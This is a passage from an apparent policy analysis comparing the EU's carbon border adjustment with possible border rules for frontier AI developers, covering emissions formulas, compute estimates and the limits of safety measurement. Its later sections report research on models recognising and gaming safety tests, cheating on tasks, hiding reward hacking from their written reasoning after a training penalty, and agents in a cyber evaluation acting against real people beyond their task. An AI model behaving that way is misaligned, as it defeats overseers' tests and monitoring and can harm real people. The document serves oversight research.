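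A developer with no staff or assets in the market could ignore the rule, so the government would need to be able to hold someone else liable. Resellers and large business customers could become liable if they bought from a developer that had not registered. Open weights often have no seller, so the liable party would be the company that offers the downloaded model as a commercial service. The rule would not reach someone who runs the model privately at home, and it is hard to see how any border measure could.

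### Regulating the model or the developer

Even if the developer answers to the government, regulators could assess each model separately or the company as a whole.

Judging each model is closer to CBAM, which charges for particular shipments of steel. A regulator can compare the model with a published threshold, and the developer knows in advance which of its products will need evidence. 玉渊谭天 argues that with China's numerical criteria, companies no longer have to guess what the regulator wants. A company with one powerful model and fifty harmless ones has to prepare evidence only for the powerful one. The foreign government also learns no more about the company than it needs to approve that model.

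But a developer can comply with such a rule selectively, much as a steelmaker can send only its cleaner steel to Europe. It could offer Europe one carefully tested model and take far more risk with the others. Judging the whole company would prevent this and would also cover the internal models discussed earlier. It also fits how companies manage safety, because the same security team usually protects all of a company's model weights.

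Some of the most useful evidence exists only for the company as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all the computing power it uses, with details of each job. Dean and Larsen concede their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With extra safeguards, they think the error could be kept to about 6%.

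California's law combines the two approaches. Its threshold of 10^26 applies to models, but a developer that has trained a model above it takes on duties as a company if its group earns more than $500 million a year. These duties include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If Nesov is right about Anthropic's largest models, Anthropic remains covered even though most of its 2026 models fall below the threshold. Some duties, such as publishing a report when a new model comes out, apply only to models above the threshold.

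This combination seems better for a border measure than either approach alone. Regulators would use compute or research spending to identify the developers that must answer for their conduct as a whole, and particular models would still have to be tested before release. The main drawback is that a foreign government would be asking to inspect a whole company because it sells one product in that country. A developer that earns 30% of its revenue in that market would probably agree, but one that earns 2% might stop selling there.

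## Calculating the carbon in an import and the charge on it

An importer of steel covered by CBAM must calculate the steel's embedded emissions, and then how many certificates to buy for them. The EU prescribes both calculations in detail. Riddell and Bonnet (2026), in *Navigating the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, a technical guide for exporters, warn that the method differs from many other international standards. A steel mill therefore can't assume that the carbon figures it already reports elsewhere will satisfy CBAM.

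### From fuel to embedded emissions

The mill first defines the boundary of its installation, which includes all the equipment that makes the covered goods. It then calculates the installation's greenhouse gas emissions. It can multiply the quantity of each fuel it burns by an emission factor, the amount of CO2 that a tonne of the fuel produces. It can also use a mass balance, which compares the carbon that enters the plant with the carbon that leaves in its products. If 300 tonnes of carbon enter in coal and 10 tonnes leave in steel, the other 290 tonnes have gone into the air. A tonne of carbon becomes about 3.67 tonnes of CO2 when it combines with oxygen, so the plant has emitted about 1,063 tonnes of CO2.

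Next, the mill attributes its emissions to production processes, because CBAM charges for a product, not a whole site. If the site makes steel sheet on one line and wire on another, the sheet should carry only the emissions from making sheet. Kamau and Orer explain that emissions from producing heat count towards the process that uses the heat, even if another plant supplies it.

The last step depends on the inputs. A simple good contains no other goods on the CBAM list, so the mill just divides by output:

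SEE = E ÷ A

A complex good contains other listed goods, which CBAM calls precursors, and the mill has to add their emissions:

SEE = E ÷ A + Σ (mᵢ × SEEᵢ)

The symbols, simplified slightly from the EU's own, mean the following:

- SEE is the product's specific embedded emissions, in tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of product.
- E is the emissions attributed to the production process over the reporting period, in tonnes.
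- A is the amount of the product that the process made in that period, in tonnes.
- mᵢ is the number of tonnes of precursor i that go into one tonne of product.
- SEEᵢ is the specific embedded emissions of precursor i.
- Σ means adding up the result for every precursor.

A hypothetical mill rolls and coats steel slabs to make sheet. Its own process emits 34,000 tonnes of CO2 a year to make 200,000 tonnes of sheet, or 0.17 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of sheet. Each tonne of sheet uses 1.1 tonnes of slab, and each tonne of slab has embedded emissions of 2 tonnes of CO2, so the slab adds 2.2 tonnes. The total is 2.37 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of sheet, 93% of it from the slab.

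If another company makes the slab, the mill depends on that company for most of its emissions figure, and the slab maker in turn needs data on its iron. When a supplier won't provide verified data, the mill can use the EU's default value for that input and real data for the rest. But it can't then use real data for earlier stages of the same supply chain, according to EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*, because the default already includes an assumption about them.

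For steel, aluminium and hydrogen, CBAM counts only direct emissions, which come from the production process. For cement and fertilisers, it also counts emissions from generating the electricity that the plant uses.

### Default values and their mark-ups

Default values differ by product and country, and the EU adds a mark-up to most of them. The National Law Review, a legal news site, describes the mark-up as an allowance for plants that differ from their national average. For most goods it is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. The mark-up for fertilisers is 1% every year, and imported electricity has none. An importer that can't establish where its goods came from has to use a higher "other country" value.

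Vietnam's default for coated flat steel, for example, is 2.607 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel in 2026. Without the mark-up it would be 2.37, the same as the invented mill's figure. The default will rise to 2.844 in 2027 and 3.081 in 2028 unless the EU revises the underlying estimate.

The mark-up has to be large because producers choose whether to supply data. Without a mark-up, every mill cleaner than average would verify its emissions, and every mill dirtier than average would use the default and be undercharged. The 2026 mark-up only partly fixes this. A Vietnamese mill that emits 3 tonnes per tonne still does better with the default of 2.607, but from 2028 it would do better to report its actual emissions.

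Some people in the industry call the data behind the defaults "illogical" or "unrepresentative", according to EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*. A correction in July 2026 added values that the EU had left out, including some for Zambia and Zimbabwe, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation. The EU has to revise all the defaults and mark-ups by December 2027.

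An AI regulator would find these defaults hard to copy. The EU had emissions estimates to start from, but a country's average safety practice is not a number that a regulator can increase by 30%.

### From emissions to certificates

The price of a CBAM certificate is a weighted average of the prices at which the EU auctions allowances in its own carbon market, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. For 2026 the Commission calculates one price per quarter, and from 2027 it will calculate one every week.

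The certificate price was €75.28 for the second quarter of 2026, almost the same as for the first, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price*. It rose to €82.32 for the third quarter, according to Crane's *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro* (2026). An importer that brought in steel in August 2026 will pay the third-quarter price, even though certificates aren't on sale yet.

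Importers can't trade certificates with each other, so they have to forecast how many they will need. From 2027 they must also hold enough at the end of each quarter to cover at least half the emissions in their imports so far that year.

The number of certificates depends on two deductions:

Certificates = Q × (SEE − B × F × C) − Q × SEE × P ÷ K

- Q is the quantity imported, in tonnes.
- B is the CBAM benchmark for the product, in tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne.
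- F is the CBAM factor, the share of free allocation still in place. It is 97.5% for 2026, 90% for 2028 and zero from 2034.
- C is a correction factor that falls below 1 only if EU plants qualify for more free allowances than the law permits in total. It did not do so between 2021 and 2025, and Riddell and Bonnet assume that it stays at 1.
- P is the carbon price paid abroad, in euros per tonne of CO2 equivalent.
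- K is the certificate price.

The first deduction, B × F × C, is the free-allocation adjustment. It gives importers roughly the same exemption that EU mills get through their free allowances. Without it, an importer would pay more than an EU mill with identical emissions.

The exemption stops at the benchmark, so an importer whose steel is dirtier than the benchmark pays in 2026 on 2.5% of the benchmark and on all emissions above it. Kamau and Orer describe CBAM as applying to 2.5% of embedded emissions that year, but that is correct only for a product whose emissions exactly match the benchmark. The dirtier foreign steel in the earlier example has embedded emissions of 2.5 tonnes and would owe about €78 a tonne in 2026 against the blast-furnace benchmark used below, so the earlier figure of less than €5 is much too low.

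Benchmarks also vary by production route. Steelmakers mostly use one of three routes, and many steel products have a separate benchmark for each:

- A blast furnace turns ore into iron with coal, and a second furnace turns the iron into steel.
- A direct-reduction plant turns ore into iron, usually with natural gas, and an electric arc furnace melts it.
- An electric arc furnace melts scrap.

For a complex good with verified data, the importer calculates the benchmark the same way as the emissions, by adding the allowance for each precursor to the allowance for the final process. OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* notes that the published benchmark for actual data is generally lower than the one for defaults because it leaves out the earlier stages.

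### The bill for 1,000 tonnes of steel

Riddell and Bonnet work through a shipment of 1,000 tonnes of coated flat steel from Vietnam, which sends about 20% of its steel exports to the EU. They use the first-quarter certificate price. At the third-quarter price of €82.32, the calculation for a blast-furnace mill with no verified data goes like this:

1. The default value of 2.607 gives embedded emissions of 2,607 tonnes of CO2.
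2. The benchmark is 1.491. Multiplying it by the 2026 factor of 97.5% gives 1.454, so the free-allocation adjustment is 1,454 tonnes.
3. The importer owes certificates for the remaining 1,153 tonnes.
4. At €82.32 each, they cost about €95,000, or €95 per tonne of steel.

The table below compares this bill with two others. The second row assumes that the same mill has verified emissions of 2.37 tonnes per tonne (the default without its mark-up) and that the benchmark is unchanged. The third row uses Riddell and Bonnet's example of steel made from scrap in an electric arc furnace, with verified emissions of 0.62 tonnes. All the figures keep the certificate price at €82.32 so that changes in the carbon market don't affect the comparison.

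| 1,000 tonnes of coated flat steel | 2026 | 2028 | 2034 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blast furnace, default value | €95,000 | €143,000 | €254,000 |
| Blast furnace, verified data | €75,000 | €85,000 | €195,000 |
| Scrap in an electric arc furnace, verified data | €42,000 | €43,000 | €51,000 |

Verifying the blast-furnace mill's emissions saves its customer nearly €20,000 in 2026 and more than €58,000 in 2034, before subtracting the cost of monitoring and verification. The charge based on default values rises by half between 2026 and 2028, and about four-fifths of that increase comes from the mark-up. The loss of free allocation matters more in later years.

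Small exporters may still prefer the default. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (2026), by the Brussels climate think tank Sandbag, estimates that the default may be cheaper than actual data for a company that exports less than 550 tonnes of Chinese flat steel a year in 2026, or less than 350 tonnes in 2034. This is presumably because much of the cost of verification is the same for a small shipment as for a large one.

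The scrap-based steel has about a quarter of the blast-furnace steel's emissions, but in 2026 its importer pays more than half as much. The scrap-based steel's benchmark is very low, so it gets almost no free-allocation adjustment. CBAM therefore rewards a switch to a cleaner production route weakly at first, and fully only when free allocation ends.

Default values can make the charge higher for cleaner steel. The EU publishes one default per product and country, so a Vietnamese mill that melts direct-reduced iron has the same default as a blast furnace. But the mill has a lower benchmark, so the charge covers more of its assumed emissions. At a certificate price of €82.32, the charge on 1,000 tonnes of its steel would be about €169,000 in 2026, compared with €95,000 for the same amount from the dirtier blast furnace. Riddell and Bonnet point out that such a mill has an especially strong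 reason to report its real emissions.

The 2034 figures are the least certain. Riddell and Bonnet cite forecasts of a carbon price of €150 to €200 by then. At €150, the default bill would be about €462,000 and the verified blast-furnace bill about €356,000. Riddell and Bonnet's figure for the default case is lower, at €391 per tonne of steel, because they keep the 2026 mark-up of 10%.

The bills could also be lower, partly because of the Commission's July proposal to slow the phase-in. Neder (2026), in *EU ETS amendments*, reports that Peter Liese, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the carbon market, also wants more free allocation. In June 2026 the Commission revised the carbon market's benchmarks for 2026 to 2030, which may change the CBAM benchmarks based on them.

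### Deducting a carbon price paid abroad

The second deduction in the formula prevents importers from paying twice for the same emissions. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) describes the EU regulation that settled the details. The deduction is based on the carbon price that the producer effectively paid, after subtracting free allowances, exemptions, refunds and other compensation.

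Vietnam had no carbon price as of March 2026. Suppose it introduced one of €20 per tonne of CO2 but gave the mill free allowances for three-quarters of its emissions. The mill would pay €20 per tonne on the remaining quarter, an average of €5 across all its emissions. It would have paid €11,850 on the 2,370 tonnes of verified emissions from the 1,000 tonnes of steel. At the certificate price of €82.32, that would reduce the number of certificates the importer owes by 144. The importer's bill would fall from about €75,000 to €64,000, a quarter of the reduction it would get if the mill paid €20 on every tonne. Sandbag expects discounts for Chinese goods to be very small because China also gives its producers free allowances.

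The conversion is approximate because it uses the average certificate price for the whole year, while goods imported in 2026 are charged at the price for their quarter. If the annual average is below €82.32, the deduction for steel imported in the third quarter will be worth slightly more than the mill paid.

An importer that relies on default values for emissions can't claim the carbon price its supplier actually paid and has to use the default price that the Commission publishes for the country. Deciding which foreign policies qualify is a separate and more political question.

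### What the tonnes leave out

Two people who apply the EU's rules to the same plant records should get nearly the same number of tonnes. Most of the argument is about the rules themselves, which have to set boundaries that physics doesn't determine.

One boundary of the calculation is the plant itself. Fuels and raw materials that aren't on the CBAM list count as having no embedded emissions, so methane that leaks from a coal mine doesn't count towards the steel made with that coal.

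Scrap also counts as having zero emissions, which is more contentious. That seems fair for steel from an old car, which has already served its purpose, but it is harder to defend for pre-consumer scrap, such as offcuts from a factory that stamps car doors. Making the steel in those offcuts may have released more than 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel only weeks earlier, yet when a furnace melts them down, the new steel is assigned only the emissions from melting and finishing. The Commission has proposed counting the emissions from making pre-consumer scrap.

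Emissions are also hard to assign when products share equipment. Many steelworks burn waste gas from their blast furnaces to generate electricity. Those emissions could be assigned to the iron or to the electricity, and the choice affects the charge because CBAM doesn't count emissions from the electricity used to make steel. The rules have to set a split, and no measurement can show which split is right. An AI regulator that assessed each model separately would likewise have to decide how to divide a developer's shared security team among its models.

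Attributing emissions to particular processes also lets a country reduce the charge on its exports without reducing its emissions. Sandbag estimates that, after the full phase-in, the charge on China's exports of goods now covered would be €1,385 million a year if they had average Chinese emissions. If Chinese companies sent their lowest-carbon products to Europe, the charge would fall to €303 million, and the emissions reported for those products could still be accurate.

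The largest omission is purchased electricity, especially for aluminium. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours. Generating that much electricity from coal can emit close to 15 tonnes of CO2, several times what the smelter itself emits, while hydropower emits almost none. The CBAM charge does not reflect this difference. One reason is that EU governments are allowed to compensate their own smelters and steelmakers for carbon costs in their power bills, so a charge on imports alone would be hard to justify.

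In April 2026 the European Parliament's lead negotiator on CBAM reform proposed extending the charge to electricity emissions in more sectors, as Riddell and Bonnet report. For the scrap-based steel in the example, this could matter more than the end of free allocation. If the furnace uses half a megawatt-hour of electricity per tonne of steel, and the grid emits 0.7 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, the steel's embedded emissions would rise from 0.62 to 0.97 tonnes per tonne. The 2034 bill for 1,000 tonnes would rise from €51,000 to about €80,000.

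## Measuring the safety of a training run

The one quantity in a training run that a regulator could count as readily as carbon is training compute. A developer can estimate it in one line:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.
- D is the number of tokens the model trains on, including repeats.

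The 6 comes from the arithmetic inside the model. For each token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

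A training run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold and below the American ones. The hardware gives a second estimate of the total. If 20,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run should take 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. If the data centre billed for 70 days, the developer would need to explain the other 35. Christoph compares this kind of check to measuring emissions at a smokestack.

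A regulator that counts compute still has to decide what to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether to count the compute that generates artificial training data, the compute lost when a run crashes and restarts, and the compute of a model that keeps learning after release. They estimate that the stages after pre-training use 10 to 20% of total training compute, up from about 1% when legislators first wrote compute thresholds. A regulator could settle these questions by decree, as the EU did when it decided to count scrap as having zero emissions.

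### Why compute measures scale and not danger

Two developers who each use 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP get the same number from the formula, even if their safety precautions differ. One could remove laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses from the training data, train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and give only a few staff access to the weights, while the other does none of this.

Compute has also become a weaker guide to capability as models gain more from reasoning during use, a problem Caputo (2025) warned about in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, in the bill California's governor vetoed that September.

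Christoph proposes a risk multiplier, which independent evaluators would help to set. The careful developer in the example would need permits for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 0.5, while the careless one would need four times as many, for 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a multiplier of 2. All of that difference comes from the multiplier, so somebody still has to measure safety.

### What makes carbon chargeable

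Embedded emissions have seven properties that make them easy to charge for:

- They have a common unit. Methane and CO2 convert into the same tonnes.
- They add up. The emissions of a steel slab plus those of rolling it give the emissions of the sheet.
- Physics provides cross-checks. The carbon that enters a plant has to leave it in some form.
- Production has a fixed end, after which nothing more goes into the total.
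- The total is permanent. Selling the steel doesn't change it.
- Measurement makes no difference to the thing measured. A tonne of coal gives off the same CO2 whether or not an inspector is present.
- Harm is roughly proportional to quantity, so a 1% error in the tonnes is about a 1% error in the harm.

Safety has none of these properties in full, though some of the gaps matter more than others.

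### Units and sums

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate chapters on misuse, safeguards against misuse, and loss of control. The misuse chapter covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation separately. Regulators have no exchange rate, like the one between methane and CO2, for calculating how much extra cyber risk would offset a given reduction in biological risk.

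Even a single narrow property is hard to measure on a common scale. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell safety or capability tests from real use. Each model was asked to classify 746 conversations and records of agents at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The answers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

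The scores depended heavily on method. Using a fixed set of questions could lower a model's score by as much as 0.08 compared with using questions chosen for that model, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. In another experiment, six models each judged real-use records generated by all six. Which model had generated a record accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judgements, enough to change which models ranked highest. The wording of a question could matter even more. On two sets of test records, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the exchange, but nearly always did when asked where the exchange came from.

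Adding scores together brings another problem, because the total depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a chance to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of attempts, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Almost all of the cheating came from two tasks. Doubling the number of tasks by adding only ones where Fable behaves well would have halved its average to about 5% with no change in the model. On other kinds of dishonesty, such as overclaiming, peralice found the two models about equal.

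CBAM can add a slab's 2.2 tonnes of emissions to a rolling mill's 0.17 because emissions don't interact. The risks of AI components can't simply be added, because the components affect one another. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that companies now combine several models with other software, and that the capabilities and risks increasingly come from the combination. A regulator that had approved each component would still have to test the whole system.

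### Instruments that disagree

A steel inspector who doubts a mill's figures can compare its fuel purchases with its carbon balance, because a mismatch means that at least one of them is wrong.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that six models with published weights recognized when they were being tested. They gave each model 1,000 prompts and collected three responses to each prompt. They first measured how well the models' internal activity indicated that a prompt came from a test, and found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in each model. They also used a separate AI model to check the responses for any remark about being tested.

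The two instruments barely agreed. The correlation between their readings never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was weaker than the best correlation from a random direction in the model's activity. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness, which left little variation to correlate, and the models were much smaller than frontier models. Still, there is no physical law like the conservation of carbon to settle which reading is right. Both may be accurate but measure different things, since a model can have an internal signal that doesn't appear in its responses.

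### No fixed end and no permanence

An AI certificate would need an expiry date because developers keep changing their models after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility that models will come to learn continuously in use, in which case there may be no finished version for a certificate to describe.

Whoever holds the weights can also change the model's behaviour without retraining it. Heidari and colleagues used only 16 pairs of contrasting prompts to find a direction in each model's internal activity that separated tests from real use. When they pushed the activity of four of the models along that direction during writing, the score for remarks about being tested rose by an average of 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. The method is imprecise, since pushing too hard could make a model produce empty or garbled text. But it takes little effort,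 and a buyer could use it the day after an inspector approved the model.

### Tests that models recognise

Li and colleagues found that the newest model in each closed-source family was the best at spotting tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly American levels within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this finding to the laboratory Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

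A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to a regulator only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test awareness the blind spot of any behavioural instrument, but it cites 2026 research by Knecht and colleagues, which found that models behaved little differently when they said they were being tested.

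Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. During each long task, the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed its success rate by a large amount, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

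The experiment with Fable 5.2 suggests the opposite. peralice took a task on which the model often cheated and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%, but only from 57% to 53% for the older Fable 5.1. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test was for, which may be why it had an effect when Hsu and Arnesen's bare statement did not.

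A test can make a model look either worse or better than it is. The EU's mark-up on default values works because the EU knows the direction of the error. A regulator that doesn't know the direction of the error in a safety test can't correct for it in the same way. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

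### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Measurement can also make the evidence less reliable during training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the written reasoning.

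*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report about a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, the use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%. An inspector who counted those words would have recorded a big improvement. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model in the first run to mention hacking less.

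If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. A steel mill would be doing something similar if it responded to a fine for black smoke by filtering out the soot and burning more coal.

A steelmaker can falsify its records, but its CO2 emissions can still be worked out from the coal it used. In Google's run, the model's written reasoning was one of the best sources of evidence, and the penalty made it less reliable. Google treats this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A border measure that charged developers for each shortcut found in their models' reasoning would give them a financial motive to apply such penalties.

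### Rare disasters

Each tonne of CO2 that a mill emits does about the same damage. But most of what an AI model does is harmless, and the danger lies in a few events that may never come up in testing.

If a model passes n independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If customers made a million similar requests a day, the model could fail 1,000 times a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, an evaluator would need about 30 million clean tests that closely resemble real use.

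A small sample can easily miss rare behavior. In Heidari and colleagues' data, about five of 3,000 responses from the model Qwen3-8B received the top score, given for adapting strategically to being tested. A sample of 300 would have had about a 60% chance of containing no such responses.

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have, and they misused it in a small number of runs. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests in real time, and said on 1 October that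 it could resume most of its work. Weighing a coil of steel carries no comparable risk, but a government that required dangerous-capability tests from every foreign developer would create more chances for such accidents.

### Behaviour, safeguards and practice

"Safety" covers three things that a rule could measure, and they are not equally hard to measure.

Most of the problems above concern model behaviour, meaning what a model can do and tends to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods of measuring it: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each has shortcomings. These methods help a developer tell whether this month's version is worse than last month's, but they are much less useful to a foreign regulator that has to compare dissimilar models from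 different companies.

A regulator can rely more on a behavioural test when it reveals danger than when it doesn't. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it can break into networks of that kind. If it fails to break in, it may lack the ability, the testers may have given it too little time, or it may have underperformed on purpose.

Safeguard strength is how hard it is to get harmful help from a model despite protections such as filters and account bans. Google's report covers whether the safeguards apply to the requests they should and whether they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. Evaluators can attack the safeguards and record how long it takes to get past them. If twenty specialists spend 500 hours and fail, the result is meaningful, but it depends on who the specialists were, and it goes out of date when someone publishes a better jailbreak. It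 is also weak evidence about a model with published weights, because anyone can run such a model without the filters.

Safety practice is what the developer does, such as whether it tested the model before release, who can copy the weights and how soon it reports an accident. An inspector can check most of this from documents, logs and staff interviews, without questioning the model, so the findings don't depend on whether the model recognises a test. The main difficulty is deciding which practices to check. The AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. The institute wants to help developers work out better ones, which could later inform formal standards, but it isn't trying to impose requirements. A border measure written now would have to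 list practices before the field had agreed on them.

### The case that practices are measurable enough

Supporters of such a measure can point out that CBAM's emissions figures have large omissions, such as the emissions from generating the electricity used to make aluminium. If the EU can charge importers based on such incomplete figures, a government can surely ask whether a developer monitors its training runs.

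Other areas of law rely on proxies. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly, American law has long regulated the company rather than each product. Christoph compares his permits to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. The risk weights in those rules are rough and banks try to game them, but he thinks imperfect pricing is better than none. In his view, a scheme needs a measurable unit and clear monitoring rules, and complying with it must be easier than evading it.

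A condition on market access requires less precise measurement than a price does. To charge for safety, a government has to determine how much safer one developer is than another, but a condition only requires it to check whether a developer did what the rule required. For many practices, the answer is yes or no. For example, an engineer can establish from the training code whether a penalty applied to a model's written reasoning. The same practices may also remain relevant as models change. Restricting who can copy the weights made sense for the models of 2024 and will probably make sense for those of 2028.

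A developer can follow every practice on a list and still produce a dangerous model. The emissions figure for a tonne of steel directly estimates the harm, apart from its omissions, but the link between a safety practice and a lower chance of disaster rests mostly on expert opinion, because disasters are too rare to test it. Google's accidental penalty illustrates the risk of relying on such opinion. Before the results came in, a regulator might well have listed penalising talk of shortcuts as good practice.

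Even so, the case for measuring practices seems strong enough to justify a minimum requirement, provided that the government can revise the list of practices quickly. It doesn't justify a price per unit of safety, because a developer that follows 18 of 20 practices may have skipped the two that mattered, so it can't be counted as 90% safe.

### A declaration for one training run

The table shows a possible declaration for the run described at the start of this section. The developer and all its answers are invented. "Countable" means two competent people with the same records would get nearly the same number. "Checkable" means an inspector with access to the records could confirm or refute the answer. "Judgement" means experts who had seen all the records could still reasonably disagree.

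| Line | The developer's answer | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 2 × 10^11 | Countable |
| Pre-training tokens | 2 × 10^13 | Countable |
| Pre-training compute | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Countable |
| Compute in later training | 4 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding crashed runs | Countable, once the rules say what to include |
| Removal of dangerous biology from the data | Filter applied to all sources | Checkable |
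| Adequacy of that filter | Little useful material remains | Judgement |
| Penalties on written reasoning | None at any stage | Checkable |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Cyber and biology tests completed before release | Checkable |
| Meaning of the test results | No serious increase in risk | Judgement |
| Ability to recognise tests | AUROC of 0.87 | Judgement |
| Attacks on the safeguards | 500 hours by outside specialists | Checkable |
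| Strength of the safeguards | Enough to deter most criminals | Judgement |
| Staff who can copy the weights | 14 | Countable |
| Serious incidents during training | One, reported within three days | Checkable, if a record exists |
| Changes to the model since testing | Two minor updates | Checkable, apart from "minor" |
| Overall risk | Acceptable | Judgement |

The line on recognising tests counts as judgement, even though its score is given to two decimal places. The same model might have scored 0.79 on different questions, and experts disagree on how much a high score should reduce confidence in the other results.

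A customs authority could sensibly multiply only the compute lines by a price, and those lines describe the size of the run. The lines that bear most directly on danger are nearly all judgements. The checkable lines fall in between and are best suited to a border rule, but an entry such as "filter applied to all sources" is only the developer's claim until an outsider has examined the data.

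## Verifying what foreign producers declare

Under CBAM, the EU accepts a steel mill's own emissions figure only after an independent verifier has checked it. The EU regulates the verifiers, and the mill hires one. Since autumn 2026, some AI developers have had outside evaluators working on their premises, but the developers choose them and largely decide what the evaluators can see.

### How a verifier checks a steel mill

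Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025), each EU country's national accreditation body decides which companies may verify producers' declarations. Its assessors visit the applicant's offices, read a sample of its files and watch its staff at work. An accreditation lasts at most five years and covers particular groups of goods, so a verifier accredited only for cement can't approve figures for crude steel. Accreditation bodies also evaluate each other, and a body that fails its evaluation can't accredit verifiers.

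The verifier begins with the mill's monitoring plan, which describes what the mill measures and how. It traces the reported figures back to their sources, such as fuel invoices, repeats the calculations and looks for furnaces or fuels that the mill left out. If the mill uses real data for slab it bought elsewhere, the verifier also needs a satisfactory report on the slab maker from an accredited verifier. About two-thirds of the work is remote document review, according to *What EU Importers and Non-EU Manufacturers Need to Understand About CBAM Verification*, a guide from SCS Global Services, which sells verification services. Verifiers spend longer on data kept in spreadsheets, because staff can easily alter them.

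*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025) requires the verifier to visit the plant in person in the first year. After that, the verifier may visit by video or skip the visit, but only if it knows the plant well, it can get all the evidence remotely, and nothing important has changed, such as the energy supply or a production line. It must normally return in person at least every two years. The verifier doesn't need a regulator's approval to replace or skip a visit.

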